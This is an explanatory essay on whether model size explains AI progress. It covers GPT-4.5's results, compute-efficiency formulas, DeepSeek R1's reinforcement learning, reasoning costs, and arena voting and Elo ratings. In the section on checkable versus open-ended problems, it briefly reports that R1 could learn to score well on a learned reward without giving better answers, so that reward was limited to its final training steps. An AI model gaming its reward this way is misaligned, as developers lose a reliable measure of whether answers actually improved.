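
In early 2025, OpenAI described two ways to improve its models. It could scale up unsupervised learning, which means training a larger model to predict more text, or teach models to reason before answering. OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as an example of the first approach and said that it had broader knowledge, invented fewer facts and better understood what people meant. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *On GPT-4.5*, Sam Altman was more guarded, calling it a giant, expensive model that "won't crush benchmarks" but had a kind of magic he had not felt before.

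Lockwood records that members of the GPT-4.5 team said each whole GPT number stood for about a hundredfold increase in compute, so the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 implied about a tenfold increase. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access to GPT-4.5, also put the increase in pretraining compute at ten times.

OpenAI changed more than the model's size in GPT-4.5. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes new alignment techniques and training data derived from smaller models, which the company credits with improving the model's grasp of nuance and its conversation. Users attribute these same qualities to "big model smell".

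OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, its standard chat model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model set to think hard.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
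| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o in every row, and its mathematics score was four times as high. But o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.5 on mathematics and on fixing software bugs, at a small fraction of the price. GPT-4.5's biggest lead over both models was on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts. That fits Li's finding that factual recall depends closely on model size.

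OpenAI also reported that GPT-4.5 gave false answers to 37.1% of the SimpleQA questions, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 declined to answer only 0.4% of the questions, so the drop in false answers came almost entirely from answering more questions correctly. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, by contrast, left about 9% of the questions unanswered.

### Who could tell the difference?

OpenAI also had human testers compare answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. Testers preferred GPT-4.5's answer in 56.8% of comparisons on creative queries, 63.2% on professional queries and 57.0% on everyday queries, according to the website DeepBenchmark, which matches OpenAI's figures to their categories.

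A win rate of 50% would mean no overall preference. GPT-4.5 won 56.8% of the time on creative queries. If testers always preferred it when they saw a difference and otherwise chose at random, they saw a difference in about 14% of those queries. Mowshowitz called the effects subtle and wished testers could have answered "about the same". Nathan Labenz, a podcast host he quotes, thought the win rate on professional queries was more impressive than it looked, because the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 only 70% of the time.

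Karpathy posted answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o to five prompts and let people vote without telling them which model wrote which. GPT-4o won four of the five rounds, according to Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025). Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* reports that GPT-4.5 received 56%, 43% and 35% of the vote on the first three questions.

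Before the votes came in, Karpathy thought everything was "a little bit better" in ways that were hard to point to. It reminded him of a hackathon two years earlier, where he and others looked for prompts on which GPT-4 clearly outperformed GPT-3.5. They found some, but striking examples were difficult to find.

Some people blamed the voters. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, wrote that many people can't recognise good writing, which they would need to do to rank models by their prose. Another commentator thought one of the two poems was clearly better and was shocked that the public preferred the other. The economist Tyler Cowen, one of the model's warmest admirers, thought it had improved only in aesthetics, which he considered about the hardest improvement to make.

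Perhaps they were right, but the argument becomes circular if liking GPT-4.5 is the evidence of good taste. Mowshowitz believed GPT-4.5 did have better taste, yet when he judged the five pairs himself, he agreed with the public on four. He often thought both answers were bad. He also asked Claude to guess which model wrote each answer and to say which answer was better, and its replies were close to random.

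The poll is weak evidence against GPT-4.5 as well, because it compared only five pairs of answers, however many people voted. If the models were equally good and each round were a coin toss, GPT-4o would still win at least four rounds 19% of the time. Karpathy distrusted such informal tests because of small samples and confirmation bias, and concluded that he did not know how good the latest models were.

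A much larger public vote had the opposite result. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between answers from two unnamed models, GPT-4.5 reached the top in many categories, including creative writing, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena*. Only weeks later, an updated GPT-4o had matched or passed it in most categories, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Can the Updated GPT-4o Really Beat GPT-4.5?*. OpenAI may have achieved this with further post-training alone, though Karpathy warned that developers had begun to tune their models to the Arena's voters.

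### Was the comparison fair?

GPT-4.5 had ten times the pretraining compute of the original GPT-4, but most people compared it with GPT-4o. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow blames much of the disappointment with GPT-4.5 on the many models OpenAI had released in between, each a little better than the last. By that account, users had already seen part of the improvement before GPT-4.5 came out.

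The ECI supports this only in part. GPT-4 scored 126.2 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, a gain of 11.4 points. The last GPT-4o of 2024 scored 129.4, so intermediate releases had delivered only about 3 of those points, and the rest came with GPT-4.5. Reasoning models had changed expectations far more. o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were already out when GPT-4.5 launched, and all scored between 139 and 143. For many users, the largest model OpenAI had ever offered was therefore worse at hard problems than cheaper models they already had. Fortune (2025) wrote that the launch only highlighted how OpenAI was struggling to stay ahead.

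To check whether extra pretraining had stopped improving models, tmychow examined how benchmark scores varied with pretraining compute across Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta had released eight text-only versions within eight months, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so their training methods should have differed little. GPT-4.5 scored at or above the level predicted by the Llama trend.

Ho and colleagues' estimates are more mixed. On their original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a gain of 0.49. In the Llama families, ten times the compute added 0.39 on average, so GPT-4.5 gained a little more than extra compute alone would predict. But OpenAI also had nearly two more years of improvements in training methods. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimate, these should have added another 0.59, for a total gain of 0.98, twice the actual gain.

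One reason may be that much of the industry's progress in methods during those years came from reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 did not have. The model may also have been old when it came out. Mowshowitz mentions speculation that OpenAI finished training it in the summer of 2024 and held it back because it was expensive to run. In either case, scaling had worked about as well as it had in Llama, and GPT-4.5 seemed weak because competitors had found cheaper ways to improve.

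OpenAI released GPT-4.1 less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5. The new model also answered without a chain of thought, and it matched GPT-4.5 on the ECI with a score of 137.5. At about the same time, OpenAI announced that it would end developers' access to GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI says GPT-5 was built on a smaller model to save money and time. Developers had usually used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then improved post-training so much that a developer could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs about as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind. The exact saving is uncertain and varies by benchmark.

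Applying the same techniques to a model as big as GPT-4.5 should have produced an even better model. But experiments on a larger model take more time and compute, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Epoch therefore expected the company to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. GPT-5's success shows that size was a poor investment in 2025, not that it has no effect.

### The falling cost of a given ability

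Ho and colleagues tried to separate compute from everything else with this formula:

C = *k* ln F + *b*

*C* is a model's capability on Ho and colleagues' scale, *F* is its training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope *k* is how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same. The remainder, *b*, is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three Llama families, assuming *b* was constant within each family, and then used *k* to calculate *b* for the leading models of each year.

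The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9.

The estimate depends heavily on which family provides the slope.

| Family used | *k* | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 5 times (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times (1–10) |
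| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times (7–50) |

A lower *k* means that compute explains less of the progress and better methods explain more. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. They thought distillation might have raised the smaller models' scores, but as far as they knew, Meta had not used it for those models. The ECI scores above suggest another explanation. Llama 3.1 includes the largest model of the three families, with 405 billion parameters, so its slope will be flatter if the gains from size shrink as models grow.

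These numbers also allow a rough estimate of how much of the improvement comes from size. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have added about 0.30 without any extra compute. That leaves 0.25, or a little under half, for growth in training compute. If developers split the extra compute evenly between parameters and text, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, size would account for about half of that remainder, or nearly a quarter of the total improvement.

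The true share could easily be much smaller or larger. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods contribute 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or from under a fifth of total progress to almost all of it. Under the formula, anything that raises scores without raising training compute also counts as better methods, including longer thinking before answering and training aimed at particular benchmarks. For part of this period, the leading models were also shrinking. By tmychow's account, GPT-4o and the Claude Sonnet of late 2024 were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and performed as well or better, so their smaller size would have held progress back.

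The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one. Ho and colleagues warn that the saving could depend on scale, but they had too little data to check. If some methods only work well on large models, part of the improvement that the formula attributes to methods would depend on size.

The sixfold fall also means that a large model's advantage does not last long. Ten times the compute adds 0.39 units, about eight months of progress at the recent rate. OpenAI's smaller models have caught up with its older flagships about that quickly. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 149.3 in March 2026, less than a point below GPT-5's score from seven months earlier. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, however.

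### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's releases in the summer of 2026 followed a similar pattern. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, scored 162.5, which was 4.8 points above Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier. Opus 5, released on 24 July at half of Fable's price, scored 161.6. In eight weeks, the cheaper Opus line had closed about four-fifths of a gap that many people had attributed to Fable's larger size.

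The remaining 0.9 points are well within the margin of error. Epoch's 90% intervals are 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 158.9 to 164.7 for Opus 5. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, in The Decoder, reported Epoch's first estimates as 161 and 159. On software engineering benchmarks alone, the two models tied.

If Opus 5 is smaller than Fable 5, this is a striking case of a smaller model catching up with a larger one, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it is. The main evidence is its price of $25 per million output tokens, against $50 for Fable 5, and price is only a rough guide to size. In November, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at $40, a fifth less than Fable 5, and said that it produced text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2 also scored higher than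 its predecessors, but its lower price doesn't prove that it was smaller.

Factual knowledge is a better clue to a model's size. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that the accuracy of open models on a test called AA-Omniscience closely tracks their size. Fable 5 set a record on this test, mainly by getting more answers right, which hints that it was larger than any earlier public Anthropic model. Opus 5 matched or beat Fable 5 on many other tests but trailed it on this one. GPT-4.5 had shown the same pattern, with its clearest lead in knowledge of obscure facts.

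Some users also found Fable better at large, open-ended jobs. In *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, Mowshowitz judged Opus 5 and Fable 5 about equally capable on most real tasks. Opus 5 often did better on a small budget, while Fable 5 or its twin Mythos 5 usually did slightly better when both had a larger one. He found Opus 5 very good at "thinking locally" but less reliable when it had to direct a whole project. He suspected this was because Anthropic chose to train Opus 5 for limited tasks under another model's direction. If so, a difference that users readily attribute to size could come from training.

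## Has reasoning improved because models are larger?

Researchers usually test reasoning with problems that take several interdependent steps to solve, so that recalling a single fact is not enough. Common choices are contest mathematics, programming, graduate-level science questions and puzzles with unfamiliar rules. A model is said to reason better if it solves more of these problems, whatever happens inside it. This definition is imperfect, since a model may have been trained on similar problems, but it lets researchers measure reasoning by counting correct answers.

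### Two models of the same size

Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 is close to a controlled experiment. DeepSeek built both on the same base model, with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, and released them 25 days apart. V3 answers directly, while R1 is a reasoning model. Epoch AI puts V3 at 133.1 on the ECI (90% interval 128.6 to 135.6) and R1 at 139.7 (137.3 to 140.8), with no overlap between the intervals.

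Alibaba's Qwen3-235B provides a second pair. In July 2025 the company released one version that answers directly and another that reasons before answering. They scored 139.0 and 144.8, a gap of 5.7 points, compared with 6.6 for DeepSeek's pair. Both gaps are larger than the 3.5 points between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Within model families, scores rise by 3 to 15 points per tenfold increase in size. At those rates, a gain as large as R1's would take somewhere between 3 and 160 times as many parameters. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate, but size cannot explain a gain between two models with the same number of parameters.

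Longer thinking may not explain all of the improvement either. DeepSeek's March 2025 update to V3 scored 137.1, although it still had no separate thinking stage. Better post-training seems to have closed over half of the gap.

### How reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. Its clearest experiment produced R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without examples of human reasoning to copy.

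For each question, the model writes 16 answers, each with a chain of thought. A program then compares the final answer with the known solution or, for programming problems, runs the code against a set of tests. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The algorithm calculates how far each answer's reward is above or below the average for its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

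If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.9, so a rare success has a bigger effect. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in the other answers less likely. It also limits the size of each update.

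The team repeated this for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. R1-Zero earned rewards only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required format, not for the reasoning itself. Yet its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised this to 86.7%.

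R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek then trained R1 in several stages, adding examples of readable reasoning and other kinds of writing. R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest, so almost all of the gain in mathematics had already come from plain reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute for that reinforcement learning at 3.75% of what DeepSeek had used for pretraining.

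The base model still matters, because the method needs some right answers to reinforce. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a type of problem 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts. That chance rises to 15% at a success rate of 1%, and to 81% at 10%. A larger or better pretrained model can therefore learn from harder problems. Guo and colleagues credit the base model with much of the potential, and note that its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code.

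Longer thinking helps because a model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, about two operations per active parameter. For R1, that is about 74 billion operations. A model can't solve a problem that needs more than this if it has to answer immediately, but a chain of 10,000 tokens uses 10,000 times as much computation. The model can also write down intermediate results to use later, or notice an error and start again. This is why R1 could do over 100 additions in one turn in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, while V3 could not do four.

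### What longer thinking costs

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, it published a chart of AIME accuracy against the compute spent on each answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reads the chart as a rise from about 20% to 80% for 100 times the compute, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. He finds that many reasoning models follow a similar trend on other tests.

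The table applies this rule to 100 problems, assuming for illustration that tokens cost $10 per million and that the shortest chain has 1,000 tokens.

| Tokens per problem | Cost of 100 problems | Problems solved | Cost of each additional solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 | 20 | |
| 10,000 | $10 | 50 | $0.30 |
| 100,000 | $100 | 80 | $3 |

Each additional solution in the last row costs ten times as much as one in the row above. The line cannot continue for another row, because that would require 110 solutions out of 100, so Ord presumes it is the middle of an S-curve. Scores for some models and tests also level off well below 80%.

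Ord argues that most of the benefit of the first reasoning models came from longer thinking. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.6, which did not reason before answering, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. After he adjusted for how few tokens Sonnet 3.6 used, it fell only slightly below the line for Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 gained more from being able to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long, which adds some 44 points at the rate above. Training a reasoning model may add only 1% to the cost of the base model, but chains of that length make every answer 30 times as expensive.

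### Does reinforcement learning run out?

A second chart in OpenAI's announcement plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning. Its line is half as steep as the first chart's. According to Ord, 100 times as much reinforcement learning took o1 from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3 shows a similar rise, from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much reinforcement learning gives the same improvement as letting the model think for three times as long.

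This was cheap while reinforcement learning was a small part of the training budget. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had reached that point. In November, Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5 and then the end of cheap gains from reinforcement learning.

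The best ECI score has since risen from 150 to 174, which is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown. But the rise doesn't refute Ord, because developers have also improved pretraining and let their models reason for longer. A stronger objection to his estimate is that the training curves all come from one company and one mathematics contest, and a better training method could change their slope.

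Khatri and colleagues found that the method does matter. They fitted this S-curve to the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved during reinforcement learning:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score near the start, C is the compute spent so far and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The team fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. Different training methods had different ceilings. Calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one test, and allowing chains of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the final score. A developer who reaches one method's ceiling may therefore be able to improve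 the model further with another method.

The closest thing to an update of Ord's analysis is *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses chess. The team pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. Using chess let the team vary both pretraining and post-training across 36 combinations, which would be far too expensive with the largest language models.

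As in OpenAI's charts, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added a constant amount to the score, but that amount was larger for models that had seen more games in pretraining. Ord's rate of exchange is therefore probably not fixed, because improving the base model also increases the gains from the reinforcement learning that follows. For the smallest model compared, which had 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the compute budget grew. Returns remained logarithmic throughout, so Ord's warning about cost still applies, although these models are thousands of times smaller than those he wrote about.

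In the chess study, reinforcement learning made models much more likely to solve a puzzle at the first attempt, but for all except the smallest it hardly changed the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. More pretraining often improved that chance more than reinforcement learning did. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move that the model had almost never chosen, and sometimes reinforced a wrong one. Much of the gain was therefore in reliability, though some came from discovering new solutions.

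### Larger models under the same training

To measure the effect of size on reasoning, researchers need to give models of different sizes the same reinforcement learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained this way on about 50,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the trained models' scores on 500 new problems of the same kind.

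| Parameters | Problems solved | Points per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 7.0% | |
| 1.5 billion | 11.6% | 10 |
| 3 billion | 18.2% | 22 |
| 7 billion | 33.8% | 42 |
| 14 billion | 45.0% | 37 |
| 32 billion | 54.0% | 25 |
| 72 billion | 60.7% | 19 |

Size clearly helps, since the largest model solved almost nine times as many problems as the smallest. Up to 7 billion parameters, the score rose less than fivefold while size rose 14-fold, although the growth could look exponential because each step up in size brought a bigger gain than the last. Beyond 7 billion, the gains shrank. They shrink in the same way when the scores are converted to odds, as in the ECI's formula, so the test's ceiling doesn't fully explain the slowdown.

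Larger models also learned more from the same reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues found that the error rate falls as a power law in training compute, with an exponent *k* that depends on the number of parameters *N*:

*k* = K / (1 + N₀/*N*)

In one fit, K is 0.135 and N₀ is 13.1 billion. With these values, ten times as much reinforcement learning removes about 10% of the remaining errors for a 7-billion-parameter model, 20% for a 32-billion one and 23% for a 72-billion one, and it would remove at most 27% for a model of any size. A 32-billion model already gets most of the benefit of being larger. Early in training, it outperformed the 72-billion model for the same compute, because a smaller model gets through more training steps. Nobody has tested whether the 27% limit holds for models with trillions of parameters, and the data include no mixture-of-experts models.

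Khatri and colleagues reported a larger benefit. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, outperformed their 8-billion-parameter dense model using one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its estimated ceiling was much higher. But the two models differ in design as well as size, so the comparison is weaker evidence about size than the Qwen series.

Pretraining data can matter as much as the number of parameters. When Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3, the 70-billion-parameter model reached about 50%, compared with about 59% for the Qwen model of nearly the same size. In the chess study, larger models improved slightly faster with reinforcement learning than smaller models trained on the same number of games, but the number of games had more effect than the number of parameters. Shen and colleagues could predict the final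 score very well from the loss at the end of pretraining. This suggests size helps reasoning mainly by lowering that loss, as extra text does. They found the same link between loss and final score in a language model trained on mathematics, though they varied only its training text and kept its size at 1 billion parameters.

### What the strongest models can do

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how an unfamiliar game-like environment works and what its goal is, without instructions. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that people could solve every environment and that the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup, which uses the same software for every model. With software adapted to each developer's models, Fable 5.2 scored 97.7% and GPT-6.2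 Astra 100%.

Scores rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months, which is remarkable progress on a test that rewards exploration over recall. But the rise is little evidence about the effect of model size. Changing the software around GPT-6.2 Astra raised its score by almost 30 points without changing its parameters, and reversed the ranking of the two models. The rise also covers most of the test's scoring range, so it cannot show how fast reasoning ability itself grew.

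The strongest models have solved nearly all of a test made from current research in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 problems with unpublished answers, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. One problem is to find a property of a black string, an extended relative of a black hole. A physicist would have to find a paper on a similar case in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and write a program to solve them without going wrong at points where the equations break down. GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 correctly, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

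Those results depend on both reasoning and knowledge. GPT-6 Astra scored 92% even without internet access, which suggests that it had memorised much of the relevant literature. Recall of obscure facts is the ability most closely linked to size, so a large model may have an advantage here that has little to do with how well it reasons. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much smaller model than DeepSeek's V4-Pro, scored 54% with the internet and 50% without. But OpenAI has not published GPT-6 Astra's size, and GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also differ in training data, methods and thinking time, so the gap between their scores cannot be attributed to size.

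Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research because known techniques are enough to solve them. But they also report that AI agents have solved several important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It concerns whether the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The agents had no existing solution to adapt, so their success shows that their reasoning can go beyond repeating known methods.

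To measure how much a model's size helped it solve a problem, researchers would have to give the same problem to a smaller model with the same training, tools and time. Large amounts of inference compute can also make a decisive difference. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it reported that a team of 1,000 agents had produced a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A single copy of the same model would have had far less compute to work with in that time.

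### Checkable and open-ended problems

Most of this evidence comes from problems with checkable answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such problems and on open-ended ones. They expect abilities to keep improving quickly, but doubt that success on checkable problems shows that AI can do research by itself. In their first test of this, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote on open-ended AI research questions.

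There is good reason to expect a gap, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable reward and open-ended work rarely has one. Andrej Karpathy explains the uneven progress of AI models this way, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. Guo and colleagues had this problem when training R1. They used a learned model of people's preferences to reward general answers, but only for the last 400 steps, because with more steps R1 could learn to score well without giving better answers.

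Training a model on one kind of problem also does not necessarily make it better at another. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests but hardly changed scores in programming and science. Some of the larger models became worse at logic puzzles.

There is a similar contrast within physics. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach a calculation with a checkable answer only after someone has built a theory, chosen a question worth asking and turned it into a calculation. As of October 2026, they knew of no notable breakthrough in physics by an autonomous agent. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark in which models must both reproduce published results and analyse modified versions of the theory, found that the remaining failures included missing arguments and problems with theoretical structure as well as algebra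 mistakes.

The case against a sharp divide between checkable and less structured work is that models keep getting better at the latter. Proving a famous conjecture requires choosing what to try, often over a long period, even though others can check the finished proof. ARC-AGI-3 scores models automatically, but they have to discover the goal themselves. In November, a month after TheoPhysEval appeared, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Skills that models learn on checkable tasks may therefore carry over to some of the less structured work that leads to a checkable result.

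It is harder to establish whether the gap is growing. One round of rejected papers shows that a gap exists, but only repeated tests, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run regularly, could show that it is widening. The comparison also needs a common scale, and acceptance by reviewers and accuracy on physics problems have different units. Scores on tests with checkable answers are also nearing the maximum. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade the leading physics benchmarks and found faulty evaluations and scores close to the maximum. On such tests, the measured gap could shrink simply because the higher score has little room to rise.

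The size of the base model may not matter more for open-ended work, even if reinforcement learning does less there. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a model judge compares answers to everyday requests, R1-Zero had a win rate of 24.7% and the finished R1 had a win rate of 87.6%, although both have the same number of parameters.

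## How can prose and design be tested when there is no right answer?

An essay or a web page has no right answer for a program to check, so a test of prose or design has to rely on somebody's preference or on a measurable property that stands in for quality. Researchers use four methods: public votes, blind judging by expert panels, language models that grade other models' work, and formulas that score novelty or variety.

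### Public votes

On Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) applies the same method to design. Participants play two browser games that different AI systems built for the same task, then vote. The site reveals which system made each game only after it stores the vote.

Collecting votes from unpaid volunteers is the cheapest way to gather human opinions in large numbers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform, planned to release 100,000 votes, and the platform's public log has since grown to about 1.8 million. The votes measure which answers visitors prefer to questions they choose themselves. The organisers cannot control how carefully people read, and according to *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), Chatbot Arena's filters were better suited to catching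 bots than careless voters.

Most arenas turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, which a program estimates from all the votes together. This is the logistic curve used in the ECI, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On that scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

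rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(win rate / (1 − win rate))

| Win rate | Odds of winning | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 57.0% | 1.3 | 49 |
| 63.2% | 1.7 | 94 |
| 76% | 3.2 | 200 |
| 90.9% | 10 | 400 |

The second and third rows show GPT-4.5's win rates against GPT-4o on everyday and professional queries. Its 56.8% win rate on creative queries corresponds to a lead of 48 Elo points.

A single score per model can misstate the gap between two sizes of the same model, because it assumes that their results against other opponents predict how they will do against each other. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that voters' preferences between sizes of one generation were 1.26 times as strong, measured in log-odds, as the scores implied. Llama 3 70B beat the 8-billion-parameter version in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, but the two models' results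 against shared opponents implied only 60.3%. The gain from almost nine times the parameters is 105 rating points by direct vote and 73 by inference. One explanation is that the two sizes give such similar answers that voters decide on the few details that differ.

Models of different sizes from the same family also tie more often than unrelated models, in 43% of votes compared with 35%. Some arenas drop ties, and others count them as half a win for each side. With 43% ties, a win rate of 64.7% excluding ties would fall to 58.4% if ties counted as half-wins, which is a rating gap of 59 points. So the same preference for a larger model can look almost twice as strong in rating points when an arena drops ties.

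Voters respond to presentation as well as content. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. After allowing for the model that wrote the answer and the other features measured, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11.0% higher odds of winning, worth 18 Elo points. The same difference in length went with 8.3% higher odds (14 points), and in variety of vocabulary with 16.8% higher odds (27 points). Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell by 48.

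Chatbot Arena makes a similar adjustment, called style control, which has been the default view of its leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). It estimates how people would vote if every answer had the same style. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) used this kind of analysis and found that length influenced preferences more than any other style feature. But an answer may be longer because it is more complete, so removing the effect of length can also remove real quality. This problem is worse for prose and design, where style is a large part of what the test is meant to measure. Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that adjusted rankings agreed better with outside tests of capability, and they recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

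### Why rating points are not units of quality

Elo ratings have the same limitation as the ECI, because equal gaps in rating mean equal odds of winning, not equal gains in quality. Suppose each new model beats the one before it in 64% of votes. Ratings then rise in a straight line, by 100 points per model, while the odds of beating the original model grow exponentially, from 1.8 to 3.2, 5.6 and 10. A steady rise in Elo therefore cannot establish that quality improves exponentially, or even linearly.

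The size of a gap also depends on how the judging works. Suppose one of two essays is slightly better and each reader has an independent 70% chance of choosing it. If each vote counts separately, the gap is 147 points. If five readers judge each pair and only the majority verdict counts, the better essay wins 84% of the time and the gap grows to 284 points, even though the essays are the same.

### Expert panels

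A panel uses trained judges instead of passing visitors. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups compared pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words, one written by a person and one by a model. The team preregistered the study, hid who wrote each excerpt and shuffled the order. Readers had to justify each choice in two or three sentences. Three experts judged each pair, and none judged their own work. They earned $75 for every ten comparisons of quality.

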